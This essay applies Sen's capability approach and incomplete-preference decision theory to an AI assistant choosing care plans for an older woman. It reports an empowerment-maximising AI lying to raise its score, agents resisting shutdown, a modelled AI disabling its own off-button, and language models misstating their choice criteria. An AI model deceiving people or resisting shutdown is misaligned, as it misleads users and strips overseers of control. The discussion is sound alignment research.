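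Heitzig and Potham list other side effects. The AI might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose Asha and Tom would each join a walking group only if the other did, and each correctly believes that the other won't. The AI could tell each of them that the other had already signed up. If both then joined, they would be able to do more, so the lie would raise the AI's score. Sharma and colleagues would count the same lie as potentially disempowering, because it distorts what people believe. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for differences between what people believe about others and what the AI believes about them.

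So far these results are about simple models. The paper calls for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach, and for eventual tests with real people.

### Whether the AI can do without knowing people's goals

Heitzig and Potham's AI needs a list of goals that a person might have and a model of how Asha would act if she had each of them, but it doesn't need information about what she wants now. Both the list and the model can contain judgements about what matters.

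The neutrality axiom counts every goal on the list equally, so a designer can give some part of life more weight by dividing it into more goals. The table shows how much power Asha would have under three possible lists if she could attain each available goal for certain.

| Possible goals on the list | {K and seven versions of D} | {R, K} |
|---|---|---|
| Running her own day; each of seven soup menus; going out | 3 bits | 1 bit |
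| Running her own day; having meals cooked; going out | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Running her own day; having meals cooked; going to the shops, the park, the library or her daughter's | 1 bit | 2.3 bits |

Nothing about Asha changes between the rows. Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem and consider making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But the result would then depend on how finely the AI's model divides those states. If the model distinguished soups more finely than destinations, a choice of soups would count for more than a choice of destinations.

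This differs greatly from Sen's view that capabilities are freedoms to live in ways people have reason to value. Under neutrality, being able to spend the night in the garden adds as much to Asha's power as being able to see her daughter. A defender can reply that neutrality protects her from having an AI or a company decide which goals are worthwhile. But this reply is weakened by the lack of a neutral way to divide up goals, since any list or model has to treat some differences as important and ignore others.

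The model of behaviour raises a similar difficulty. Heitzig and Potham include habits, social norms and limited rationality in it, and they describe the habits and norms as the parts that depend most on meaning. Suppose the model predicts that women of Asha's age who want to go out succeed only half the time, because they tend to give up. Her capability to go out under R is then 0.5, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the sum instead of 1, so {R, K} gives her 0.32 bits instead of 1. If the prediction is right, it could give the assistant a reason to help her keep going. If it is a stereotype, the assistant will undervalue R because of a false belief about older women.

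One way to bring Sen's concern back in is to give each goal a weight:

I = log₂ (the sum of w × C^ζ over all possible goals)

When results are certain, each C is either 1 or 0, and the sum is the total weight of the goals Asha can attain. This is the diversity measure with goals in place of attributes. With the weights from the diversity example, the totals are again 7 for {R, K} and 5.7 for the set with seven versions of D, which come to 2.8 bits and 2.5 bits. R now ranks higher because someone gave going out more weight than soup.

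Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could learn such weights by watching what people do, as a compromise between empowering them and serving their actual goals. But Asha's score would then depend on what she wants, and the assistant could raise it by steering her towards goals that are easy to attain. Fixing the weights in advance would remove that incentive, but someone other than Asha might then have to choose them.

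## Partial rankings of capabilities

Sen thinks rough weights are often enough, though fixing the weights in advance seems to require exact numbers. Exact numbers would be hard to defend, such as a weight of 0.43 for nourishment rather than 0.44. Rough weights give a partial ranking, which is transitive but leaves some pairs of options unranked. How useful the ranking is depends on which pairs it leaves out.

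### Ranking without weights

In his lectures on the standard of living, Sen begins with comparisons that need no weights. In what he calls the dominance partial ordering, one life ranks above another if it has more of some valued functioning and no less of any other. For example, if three plans are scored on nourishment, mobility and company, plan D (9, 3, 3) and plan R (7, 7, 6) both dominate plan K (6, 3, 3). D scores higher than R on nourishment but lower on mobility and company, so dominance leaves D and R unranked.

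Dominance settles fewer comparisons as the list grows. If people's scores on different functionings were unrelated, one of two lives would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three functionings, but only once in 512 times with ten, the length of Nussbaum's list. In practice deprivations tend to go together. Someone very poor is often worse fed, worse housed and less healthy than someone very rich, and Sen expects dominance to give many clear verdicts across such gaps. (Where people's values differ, it can also conflict with other reasonable requirements, as we saw earlier.)

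Sen's comparison of China and India in the early 1980s is less one-sided. Life expectancy was 67 years in China and 55 in India, and over two-thirds of Chinese people could read, compared with about a third of Indians. But China had suffered a major famine in 1959–61, and its citizens had less access to news. Neither country did better in every respect, but we still learn a good deal about both from the comparison.

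National income would rank China and India immediately, but the available figures conflict. According to the World Bank, income per head grew by 5.0% a year in China and 1.3% in India from 1960 to 1982, leaving China 19% ahead. These figures imply that China's income per head was little more than half of India's in 1960, whereas the economist Simon Kuznets had estimated that China was about 20% ahead in 1958. Sen asks why we should reject being "vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong".

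### Ranges of weights

Listing a functioning as valuable amounts to giving it a positive weight without saying how large. Sen suggests narrowing this down to a range. The intersection ranking then keeps only the verdicts on which every admissible set of weights agrees. If x and y are two lives, x ranks above y when:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ for every admissible set of weights

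If all positive weights are admissible, this ranking is the same as dominance. As the range of admissible weights narrows, more pairs can be ranked, and with a single set of weights the ranking is complete.

To apply this to Asha, let w be the weight on nourishment, and split the remaining 1 − w equally between mobility and company. D then scores 3 + 6w and R scores 6.5 + 0.5w, so D scores higher only if w is more than 7/11, or about 0.64.

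| Weight on nourishment | K | D | R | Better of D and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 | R |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 6.75 | R |
| 7/11 | 4.91 | 6.82 | 6.82 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 6.9 | D |

If the admissible weights run from 0.2 to 0.5, R ranks above D, and nobody has to say which weight in that range is correct. If they run from 0.2 to 0.8, R and D are unranked relative to each other. K comes last in both cases.

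The choice of range can therefore decide whether R ranks above D. R ranks higher if the designer stops at 0.63, but extending the range to 0.65 leaves the pair unranked. Sen says the weights may come from the person's own valuations or from standards widely shared in her society, depending on the purpose of the comparison. Asha's own valuations might not settle the ranking. We imagined her giving weights of 6, 4 and 2, and then 6, 1 and 1 after years indoors. R ranks higher under the first set and D under the second, so an assistant that couldn't tell which to trust would have to leave the pair unranked.

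When Asha's wish to run her own day is added as a fourth functioning, the plans become K (6, 3, 3, 9), D (9, 3, 3, 4) and R (7, 7, 6, 3), and none dominates any other. A version of R in which she sets her own timetable scores (7, 7, 6, 8), which is higher than K on three functionings and one point lower on the fourth. It ranks above K as long as each functioning gets at least a tenth of the total weight. That is a fairly weak assumption, and it gives the assistant a reason to suggest the new version without claiming to know how much Asha's independence matters compared with her diet.

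### From single lives to capability sets

We can extend these rankings to capability sets by ranking set A at least as high as set B if, for every option in B, A contains one that ranks at least as high. By dominance alone, {D, K} and {R, K} both rank above {K}, but neither ranks above the other. {D, R, K} ranks above all three, so offering both plans is better than offering one.

If the weights make R better than D, {R, K} ranks above {D, K}. Sen reaches the same verdict on sets of this form.

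If we score only nourishment, mobility and company, {R} ties with {R, K}, so Sugden's worry about liberty applies to the rule. A designer who values Asha's ability to refuse R has to protect it separately.

### Tentative and assertive incompleteness

Two options may be unranked because we haven't finished comparing them, or because we have finished and found no ranking. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls the first kind of incompleteness tentative and the second assertive.

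Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the exercises would work for Asha. A month's trial might show that they did nothing for her mobility or social life, leaving R at (7, 3, 3), which D would dominate. Or she might start cooking so well that R's nourishment score rose to 9, and R would dominate D. Until the trial, the incompleteness is tentative. If the trial confirmed the original scores, and any weight from 0.2 to 0.8 still seemed reasonable after careful thought, the incompleteness would be assertive, and more measurements of her walking speed wouldn't help rank R and D.

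Sen illustrates the assertive kind with a man called Ashraf, who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may reason as far as he can and conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. Many people will think the thousand lives obviously matter more, but they can probably find another pair of outcomes that they can't rank. Ashraf can still rank other pairs, and would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria.

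Sen denies that the difficulty in ranking capabilities comes from the lack of a common unit. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without measuring both on one scale. Similarly, we could still rank R above K even though nourishment and mobility have no natural common unit.

### Why unranked options aren't equal

D and R aren't necessarily tied just because we can't rank them, as the small-improvement test shows. *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) traces the modern form of this test to the philosopher Joseph Raz. If two options are exactly equal, any improvement to one makes it better than the other. So if neither option is better, and slightly improving one still doesn't make it better than the other, they weren't equal.

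Suppose better recipes raise R's nourishment from 7 to 7.1. If w is fixed at 7/11, D and R were tied before the change, and R now ranks above D. If w can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, R is better than it was but still not better than D, because D scores 7.8 to R's 6.98 when w is 0.8.

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, disputes the objection that one plan really is better and we just don't know which. She gives a case where ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and find neither better. A slightly more fragrant tea would be better than the first tea, but you don't find it better than the coffee. You don't seem to be missing any fact about how they taste to you. She admits that the objection has more force for careers or ways of life, where our judgements have less authority, but she thinks it is still mistaken there.

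### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

Philosophers who accept the test disagree about what it shows. Raz concludes that the two options are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks they can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par".

Chang assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they aren't equally creative. She then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to someone hopeless. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. She holds that a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. *Parity and Comparability* (Andersson, 2016) objects that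 the premise about small changes may assume what she needs to prove, since it leaves very little room for incomparability.

The intersection ranking conflicts with Chang's premise if we read "unranked" as "incomparable". With weights from 0.2 to 0.8, D ranks above a version of R with mobility 0.9, but D and a version of R with mobility 1.1 are unranked. So a designer who uses the ranking must either reject the premise or allow that some unranked pairs are on a par, though neither choice changes the arithmetic.

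The philosopher John Broome thinks the explanation is vagueness. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) compares an adventurous career with a series of secure ones that differ only in pay. The best-paid secure career is better than the adventurous one and the worst-paid is worse, but for some salaries in between, neither seems better. On what he calls the hard view, it is false that either career is better in these cases. On the soft view, it is neither true nor false, much as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

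Broome originally defended the soft view with a "collapsing principle": if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better. He imagines naming a suburb after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater, but not false that Exe is, then Exe should clearly get the suburb. The principle implies that a hard zone would need perfectly sharp edges, which is difficult to believe when the options are careers.

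Luke Elson found a counterexample to the principle. He prefers holidays in large countries to holidays in other countries, and size makes no other difference to him. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, and so definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, and so France is definitely not large. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome accepts the counterexample but still thinks that, for betterness, incommensurability is vagueness. *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (Elson 2017) also defends the vagueness view, without using the principle. By contrast, *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) gives a formal model that allows for both incommensurability and vagueness.

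The soft view fits the intersection ranking closely. On the theory of vagueness that Broome uses, a vague claim is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. If each admissible set of weights is one way of making "better for Asha" precise, D is definitely better than R only when it is better on every set. Every set of weights makes D better, R better or the two equal, so on the soft view it is definitely true that one of these holds, though it may be indefinite which. If the plans are instead incomparable, all three are false.

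The soft view also gives an assistant some reason to favor one of two unranked options. If R's nourishment rose from 7 to 8, R would beat D for any w below about 0.78 instead of 0.64. The pair would still be unranked for weights up to 0.8, but R would win over a wider range of them. Broome thinks that as an option improves in this way, the case for choosing it gets stronger, even before it becomes definitely better.

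Ruth Chang objects, in the same collection, that stipulating what "better" means can't tell us which career to follow, although stipulating what "bald" means can settle a borderline case of baldness. On her view, as Broome describes it, people facing a hard choice can create reasons for themselves by committing to one option. If that is right, Asha could give herself a reason to choose R by committing to getting out more, and an assistant that picked R for her would skip the commitment that makes R the right choice.

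### Optimal and maximal options

We can choose reasonably without settling that dispute. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen distinguishes two standards:

- An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option.
- An option is maximal if no other option is better.

Every optimal option is maximal, and if the ranking is complete and transitive, every maximal option is also optimal. When some pairs are unranked, a maximal option may not be optimal. If the plans are judged by nourishment, mobility and company, with weights from 0.2 to 0.8, D and R are both maximal, but neither is optimal. K is neither maximal nor optimal, because D and R both rank above it. If the assistant could recommend only an optimal plan, it could not recommend any of the three.

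Sen illustrates choice under a partial ranking with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks. He supposes that the donkey couldn't work out which haystack was better. Either was still better than starving, so it should have eaten one. People usually say that the donkey was indifferent between the haystacks, but then it would have lost nothing by eating either. Sen (1997) had already stressed, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, that we may have to choose before we finish judging.

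An assistant that waited until it could rank D and R would be in a similar position, because Asha would get K by default. But K resembles starvation only if we ignore her wish to run her own day. If we count running her own day as a functioning and allow all positive weights, K is maximal too, so the assistant has no grounds for ruling out her favourite plan.

When several options are maximal, maximality doesn't determine which one to pick, and Sen accepts that reasoning alone can't either. Andersson and Herlitz report that Ruth Chang doubts maximality is enough for a rational choice. Someone who picks a maximal option each time can also end up with an option worse than one she passed up, which is the worry behind money-pump arguments.

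### Whether partial rankings fail when we need them most

A partial ranking settles comparisons where one option is better in nearly every way, but people could usually have made those comparisons without a theory. It may not settle whether a poor district should spend its budget on clean water or a clinic, which is the kind of choice officials most want help with.

Sen argues that people can settle many urgent questions of justice without agreeing on the best society. Adam Smith, the Marquis de Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all argued for abolishing slavery. Sen imagines that Smith would have given markets a larger place in the society that followed than Wollstonecraft would have, but they could still agree that ending slavery was an improvement. The same goes for preventing famines and epidemics. Rawls's theory requires agreement on a single set of principles before it can be used to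 choose a just society's institutions, while Sen's approach requires agreement only on particular comparisons, after public discussion has brought people's partial rankings as close together as it can. Sen remarked in the earlier lectures that "there is no great failure in the inability to babble", by which he meant that leaving the remaining pairs unranked isn't a serious flaw.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can't judge injustice without a complete ranking. It helps the district less, because the officials still have to decide how to spend its money. They can rule out projects that are worse than water or a clinic on every reasonable weighting, but they need another way to choose among the rest, such as a vote, and the people who lose may have reasonable weights too. Asha's assistant has an easier task when its ranking doesn't settle a choice, because the choice mainly affects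 her and it can ask her.

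## Whether an AI agent needs a complete ranking

Asha's assistant can leave D and R unranked and ask her. A well-known argument in decision theory implies that leaving options unranked is a defect, because an agent that does so can make a series of swaps, each acceptable by its own ranking, and end up with something worse than it started with. If the argument is sound, a capable AI would need a complete ranking, and Sen's partial rankings would be a poor basis for an AI objective.

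### Where completeness enters expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns an agent's ranking of lotteries, which are options with known probabilities. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out its four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). For any lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: X is at least as good as Y, or Y is at least as good as X.
- Transitivity: if X equals or beats Y, and Y equals or beats Z, then X also equals or beats Z.
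- Independence: if X is better than Y, it stays better when we mix both with the same chance of Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

An agent obeys all four exactly when some utility function u represents it as maximising expected utility.

The usual proof finds u by matching each option to a gamble between the best option and the worst. Suppose B is a plan that combines D's food with R's mobility and company, (9, 7, 6), and K is the worst plan available. We raise the probability p of getting B instead of K until the gamble is as good as D, and set u(D) = p. Completeness guarantees that at every p the gamble is worse than D, better than D or as good as D. Continuity prevents a jump from worse to better, so at some p the two must be equally good.

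Without completeness there may be no such point. If the weight on nourishment can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the gamble is worse than D when p is below about 18%, better when p is above about 77%, and unranked against D in between. We could record this range instead of a single number, but ranges lose information. D−, a slightly worse version of D with nourishment of 8.9, has a range of about 17% to 75%. The two ranges overlap almost completely, although D is better than D− on every weighting.

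### Using a set of utility functions

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, the mathematician Robert Aumann (1962) showed that an incomplete ranking can still have a utility function. If x is better than y, then u(x) is greater than u(y), but a higher number doesn't imply a better option. For example, with a weight of 0.5, Asha's scores are 6.75 for R and 6 for D, even though the plans are unranked. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the paper's theorems, which holds if finitely many linear functions define the ranking or if the continuity assumption is stronger.

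To recover the ranking exactly, we need several functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that, under suitable technical conditions, an agent that obeys the remaining axioms has a set U of utility functions such that:

X is at least as good as Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every u in U

The set of utility functions is also unique in a well-defined sense. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets it as a family of complete rankings that must be unanimous, and suggests that the person may be unsure about her future tastes.

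In Asha's case, each weight from 0.2 to 0.8 gives one function. Because the scores change linearly with the weight, we need to check only 0.2 and 0.8.

| Option | Score at weight 0.2 | Score at weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| K | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| D | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| D− | 4.18 | 7.72 |
| R | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Coin toss between D and R | 5.4 | 7.35 |

An option ranks above another if it scores higher in both columns. D ranks above D−, and everything else ranks above K, but R is unranked against D, D− and the coin toss. An agent with this ranking can still weight scores by probability and compare risky plans, using two numbers where an ordinary expected-utility maximiser uses one.

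### The money pump

Suppose an assistant has arranged D, and a supplier offers to exchange it for R. The two are unranked, so the assistant accepts. The supplier then offers D− for R. These are unranked too, so the assistant accepts again, and Asha now has a worse version of the plan she started with. If the supplier kept taking 0.1 off the nourishment each round, 11 rounds would bring it down to 7.9. The pump would then stop, because the assistant would refuse to give up R for the next version of D, which at 7.8 ranks below R on every weight from 0.2 to 0.8.

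The argument from this case to completeness has four premises:

1. An agent may choose either of two unranked options.
2. Only the options still open should affect its choice.
3. It is irrational for an agent that knows what offers are coming to accept something worse than it could have kept for free.
4. Preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational everywhere.

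Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends versions of all four. He supports the last by arguing that an agent's rationality can't depend on which situations it happens to meet. But he admits that the simple pump doesn't force anyone to lose. The assistant could just as well keep R at the second offer, in which case the supplier would have given up R for D. So he constructs another pump that is meant to work on an agent that knows all the offers in advance.

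Let D−− be a version of D with nourishment of 8.8, and R− a version of R with nourishment of 6.9. The assistant starts with D and faces these offers, each of which it receives only if it has refused the ones before:

1. Exchange D for D−.
2. Exchange D for D−−.
3. Exchange D for R.
4. Exchange D for R−.

Gustafsson reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where D and R− are unranked, so the assistant might take R−. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with something worse than R, and couldn't lead to anything better than R, so it should take R. The second offer is then a choice between D−− and R, which are unranked, so it might take D−−. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with D−−, and couldn't lead to anything better than D−. The assistant takes D−, although it could have kept D by refusing all four offers.

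The assistant loses here because it guards against its own later choices. At each step, it assumes that it might later pick the worse of two results for no reason, and that it can do nothing now to prevent this.

### Remembering what the agent passed up

Thornley proposes the rule that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An assistant that gave up D for R would then refuse D−. In Gustafsson's series, it would refuse R− at the fourth offer because it had already turned down R. Since it knows this from the start, it has no reason to pay for protection at the first offer, and it ends with either D or R.

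Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent foresees the offers. Suppose the agent turned down X, and the rule now forbids Y because Y is worse than X. If the only alternative, Z, were worse than Y, then by transitivity Z would also be worse than X. Y and Z would both be worse than X, so an agent that foresaw these offers would have taken X instead of turning it down.

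Gustafsson discusses a similar idea as one of six forms of resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to a plan it has adopted. Some forms require the agent to act against its present preferences or to change them, and he argues that neither approach defends the original preferences. In the milder form that matters here, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to do something else. Gustafsson accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he sees nothing irrational in departing from the plan. Once R has gone, the fact that the assistant could have had it no longer bears on the choice, and D and R− are still unranked.

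That may be right about what rationality requires, but a designer needs much less. Gustafsson finds no fault with an assistant that chooses D over R− at the last offer. If both choices are permissible, someone can build an assistant that reliably makes the one that avoids a loss. Premise 2 could then be true of rational agents without implying that an AI with unranked options will lose anything. Thornley draws the same distinction when he says no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility must follow a strategy worse than another available to them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation, and money-pump arguments rely on assumptions that an AI may not satisfy.

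The rule has practical drawbacks. The assistant needs a reliable record of what it turned down, and the supplier could start the pump again if an update erased that record. If one assistant managed Asha's meals and another her exercise, the two would have to share the record. The rule also depends on the ranking staying the same. If Asha came to dislike everything about D except its simplicity, having once passed it up shouldn't stop her from choosing a simpler but less nourishing version.

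### Whether the gaps survive repeated choices

Petersen (2023) develops a more general rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent finds the whole plans that are acceptable now and picks any to which it did not prefer another of these plans at an earlier point. Petersen proves that agents using this rule can avoid accepting a sure loss or missing a sure gain, including under uncertainty if they plan ahead appropriately. His results require only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

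One worry is that such a rule might gradually complete the ranking in practice. After exchanging D for R, the assistant has to refuse D− every time, as if it ranked R above D−. Petersen replies that an agent which foresaw the offers could have chosen differently at the start, so its behaviour doesn't show that R is better. He accepts that past choices can dictate later ones when unexpected options appear, but he proves that this effect has limits. The agent can still choose either of two unranked options if no other option beats them. D and R meet this condition when the alternatives are K and the worse versions of each plan.

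He also proves that at least as many choices always remain open as there are separate groups of options. This result assumes that if x can be ranked against y, and y against z, then x can be ranked against z. Asha's plans don't satisfy that condition, because D and R can each be ranked against K but not against each other.

Much of the interest in these gaps comes from trying to build an AI that lets people switch it off. Thornley showed that an agent that prefers its off button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. Exact indifference would avoid both problems, but any small advantage to staying on would make the agent prefer to stay on. An agent with a gap between the two options can still lack a preference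 when one of them improves slightly, so Thornley proposes training agents not to rank being shut down against continuing. Heitzig and Potham's AI has no such gaps, since its power measure gives every outcome a single score, and under most settings it disabled the button that would destroy it.

In a comment on Petersen's article, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objects that the agent's actual behavior matters here, rather than the other options it was permitted to choose. If it arbitrarily chose a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then protected that plan, the earlier gap in its ranking would offer little reassurance. So avoiding money pumps is not enough to make an AI easy to switch off.

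### An agent as a committee

An agent can also avoid the pump by refusing every swap between unranked options. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth models such an agent as a committee of expected-utility maximisers, each with a veto. For Asha's assistant, one member could use a weight of 0.2 and the other a weight of 0.8. The first vetoes any move from R to D and the second vetoes any move from D to R, so the committee keeps whichever plan it has.

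Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that committee members would do better by making a contract that completes their ranking. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the assistant will have D− and be offered R, and a 60% chance that it will have R and be offered D. Without the contract, the committee vetoes both exchanges. Under the contract, the second member allows half of the exchanges of D− for R, and the first member allows a third of the exchanges of R for D.

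| Final plan | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| D− | 40% | 20% |
| R | 60% | 60% |
| D | 0% | 20% |

The chance of R is the same, but a 20% chance of D− has become a 20% chance of D, which both members prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps like these have a reason to remove them.

The example shows that vetoing every unranked option can waste opportunities, but not that completing the ranking is the only remedy. If the assistant had D− and could foresee both offers, it could exchange D− for R and then R for D. Thornley's rule permits this because D isn't worse than any option the assistant passed up along the way. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that their committee members are oddly short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Members who disagreed about which offers were likely might not find terms that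 suited them both.

Neither argument shows that an AI has to rank D against R. The agent does need foresight or a memory of what it has turned down. Many practical systems also get their rankings from methods that always produce a complete one.

### Why a single reward closes the gaps

An AI that scores plans by a single reward has a complete ranking, even if nobody meant to give it one, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a 2023 paper by Michael Bowling and colleagues, identifies which goals can be expressed as a sum of rewards over time. It applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms to an agent's possible histories and adds a condition about time. Under this condition, putting the same first step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor. Since completeness is one of the four axioms,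 the result doesn't support using a scalar reward for a goal that leaves some histories unranked.

Pairwise training data close the gaps earlier, when annotators have to pick one of two answers. Suppose they always choose D over D− but choose R half the time against either. No reward model can fit these choices exactly, because it would have to score R equal to both D and D− while scoring D above D−. With equal numbers of all three comparisons and β set at 1, the best-fitting scores put D above R by about 0.76 and R above D− by the same amount. The model then predicts that annotators will choose D over R 68% of the time, when they actually do so 50% of the time. A system trained to maximise the score would always choose D.

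Forced choices could also make an AI less willing to defer to people. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies assistance games, in which an AI tries to serve a person's utility function but has to learn it from her choices. The AI can act, do nothing or leave the decision to her. If she is fully rational, the AI is always willing to defer. But someone who has to choose between options she can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the AI will mistake this for irrationality. If it is also too confident about what she wants, it has less reason to let her decide. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the AI has to represent its own uncertainty and allow her preferences to be incomplete.

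One proposed remedy for the off-switch problem gives up a different axiom, continuity. It gives an instruction to shut down strict priority over every other task, so no amount of useful work can outweigh it. Sen rejected such priorities between functionings, on the grounds that a tiny gain in nourishment shouldn't outweigh a large gain in mobility. His objection is much weaker when applied to a stop command.

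### Keeping several rewards apart

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention vector or interval utilities as ways to represent incomplete preferences. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses vectors. The assistant would receive separate rewards for nourishment, mobility and company, add up each over time, and keep every policy that no other policy beats. With weights from 0.2 to 0.8, it would discard K and keep D and R.

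Finding those policies usually means temporarily returning to single scores. A common method is to train a policy for each of many weightings and collect the results. Asha's case needs only a few weightings, but with ten capabilities, varying the weights in steps of a tenth gives 92,378 combinations. Designers can instead train one network that takes the weights as an input, though it still has to perform well for every weighting.

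This method can also miss compromises. Suppose plan M gives Asha (8, 4.5, 4.5). It scores 5.2 at a weight of 0.2 and 7.3 at 0.8, so neither D nor R ranks above it. Yet at every weight, either D or R scores higher than M, so a search for the best plan at each weight will never return M. The coin toss between D and R ranks above M, scoring 5.4 and 7.35 at those weights, so an agent that obeys independence should prefer the toss. Asha might reasonably prefer the certainty of M, but then her wish for certainty has to count as part of the outcome.

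### Acting when two options are unranked

The assistant eventually has to act, however it represents its ranking. The simplest rule is to pick any maximal option. The assistant can't then be criticised for choosing something worse, but whoever decides how it picks among maximal options gains a lot of power. A company that earned more from D could have the assistant choose D every time without violating the ranking. Random picking would prevent this, but it would treat people with identical needs differently.

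Language models may not follow such a rule reliably. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on problems such as allocating resources and matching people. Models often chose a solution with a different property from the one they gave as their aim, and did so more often when preferences were incomplete or tied. When preferences were incomplete, they tended to choose whatever matched the most people, regardless of their stated aim. An assistant might likewise say it was choosing impartially among maximal plans and then favour the one with the highest total score.

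Keeping the current plan unless something ranks above it is easy and protects against the money pump. But if we count only nourishment, mobility and company, the assistant should leave K under this rule, and whether it moves to D or R depends on which becomes available first. If D becomes available on Monday and R on Tuesday, Asha gets D and keeps it. If the order is reversed, she gets R. When we also count running her own day, K is maximal, so the assistant leaves her where she is. This respects her present choice, but the assistant would do the same for someone who had never heard of the alternatives.

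Completing the ranking with chosen weights always gives an answer, which makes it attractive for training. But a very small difference in an arbitrary number can have large effects. At a weight of 0.65, D beats R by only 0.075 points. An assistant using that weight for a thousand people with the same scores would give them all D, and anyone whose right weight was 0.2 would lose 2.4 points. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, suggests a way to limit this. In his theory, a preference is indeterminate when the person's confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for what is at stake. If we apply this to weights, the assistant could use a rough best guess to choose this week's soup but require agreement across the whole range of weights before changing how Asha lives.

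Asking Asha questions takes her time and attention, and too many may lead her to agree just to end the conversation. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) describes a web agent that has a catalogue of attributes that might matter and asks about a few whose values it doesn't know for the user. It favours lasting preferences over passing details, skips questions the user has already answered or refused, and is not allowed to guess a value. One question about how Asha weighs better food against getting out would be more useful than twenty about menus, because her answer could settle the comparison between D and R.

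Asha's stated preferences may differ from her choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares the two kinds of information in an online experiment on choices between lotteries. Participants made choices and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose for them. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to build agents from both kinds of information, then evaluated the agents by how well they predicted people's choices. This test is sensible when people have a definite preference, but it gives an agent no credit for recognising that someone has none. An assistant tuned only to predict Asha's choices would learn to stop asking her even when she might still be undecided.

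She may also reply that she can't say which plan is better. The assistant can then describe D and R, let her choose, and record the one she turned down. If she chose R and a supplier later offered her D−, the assistant could remind her that she had been offered D and try to get D for her instead.
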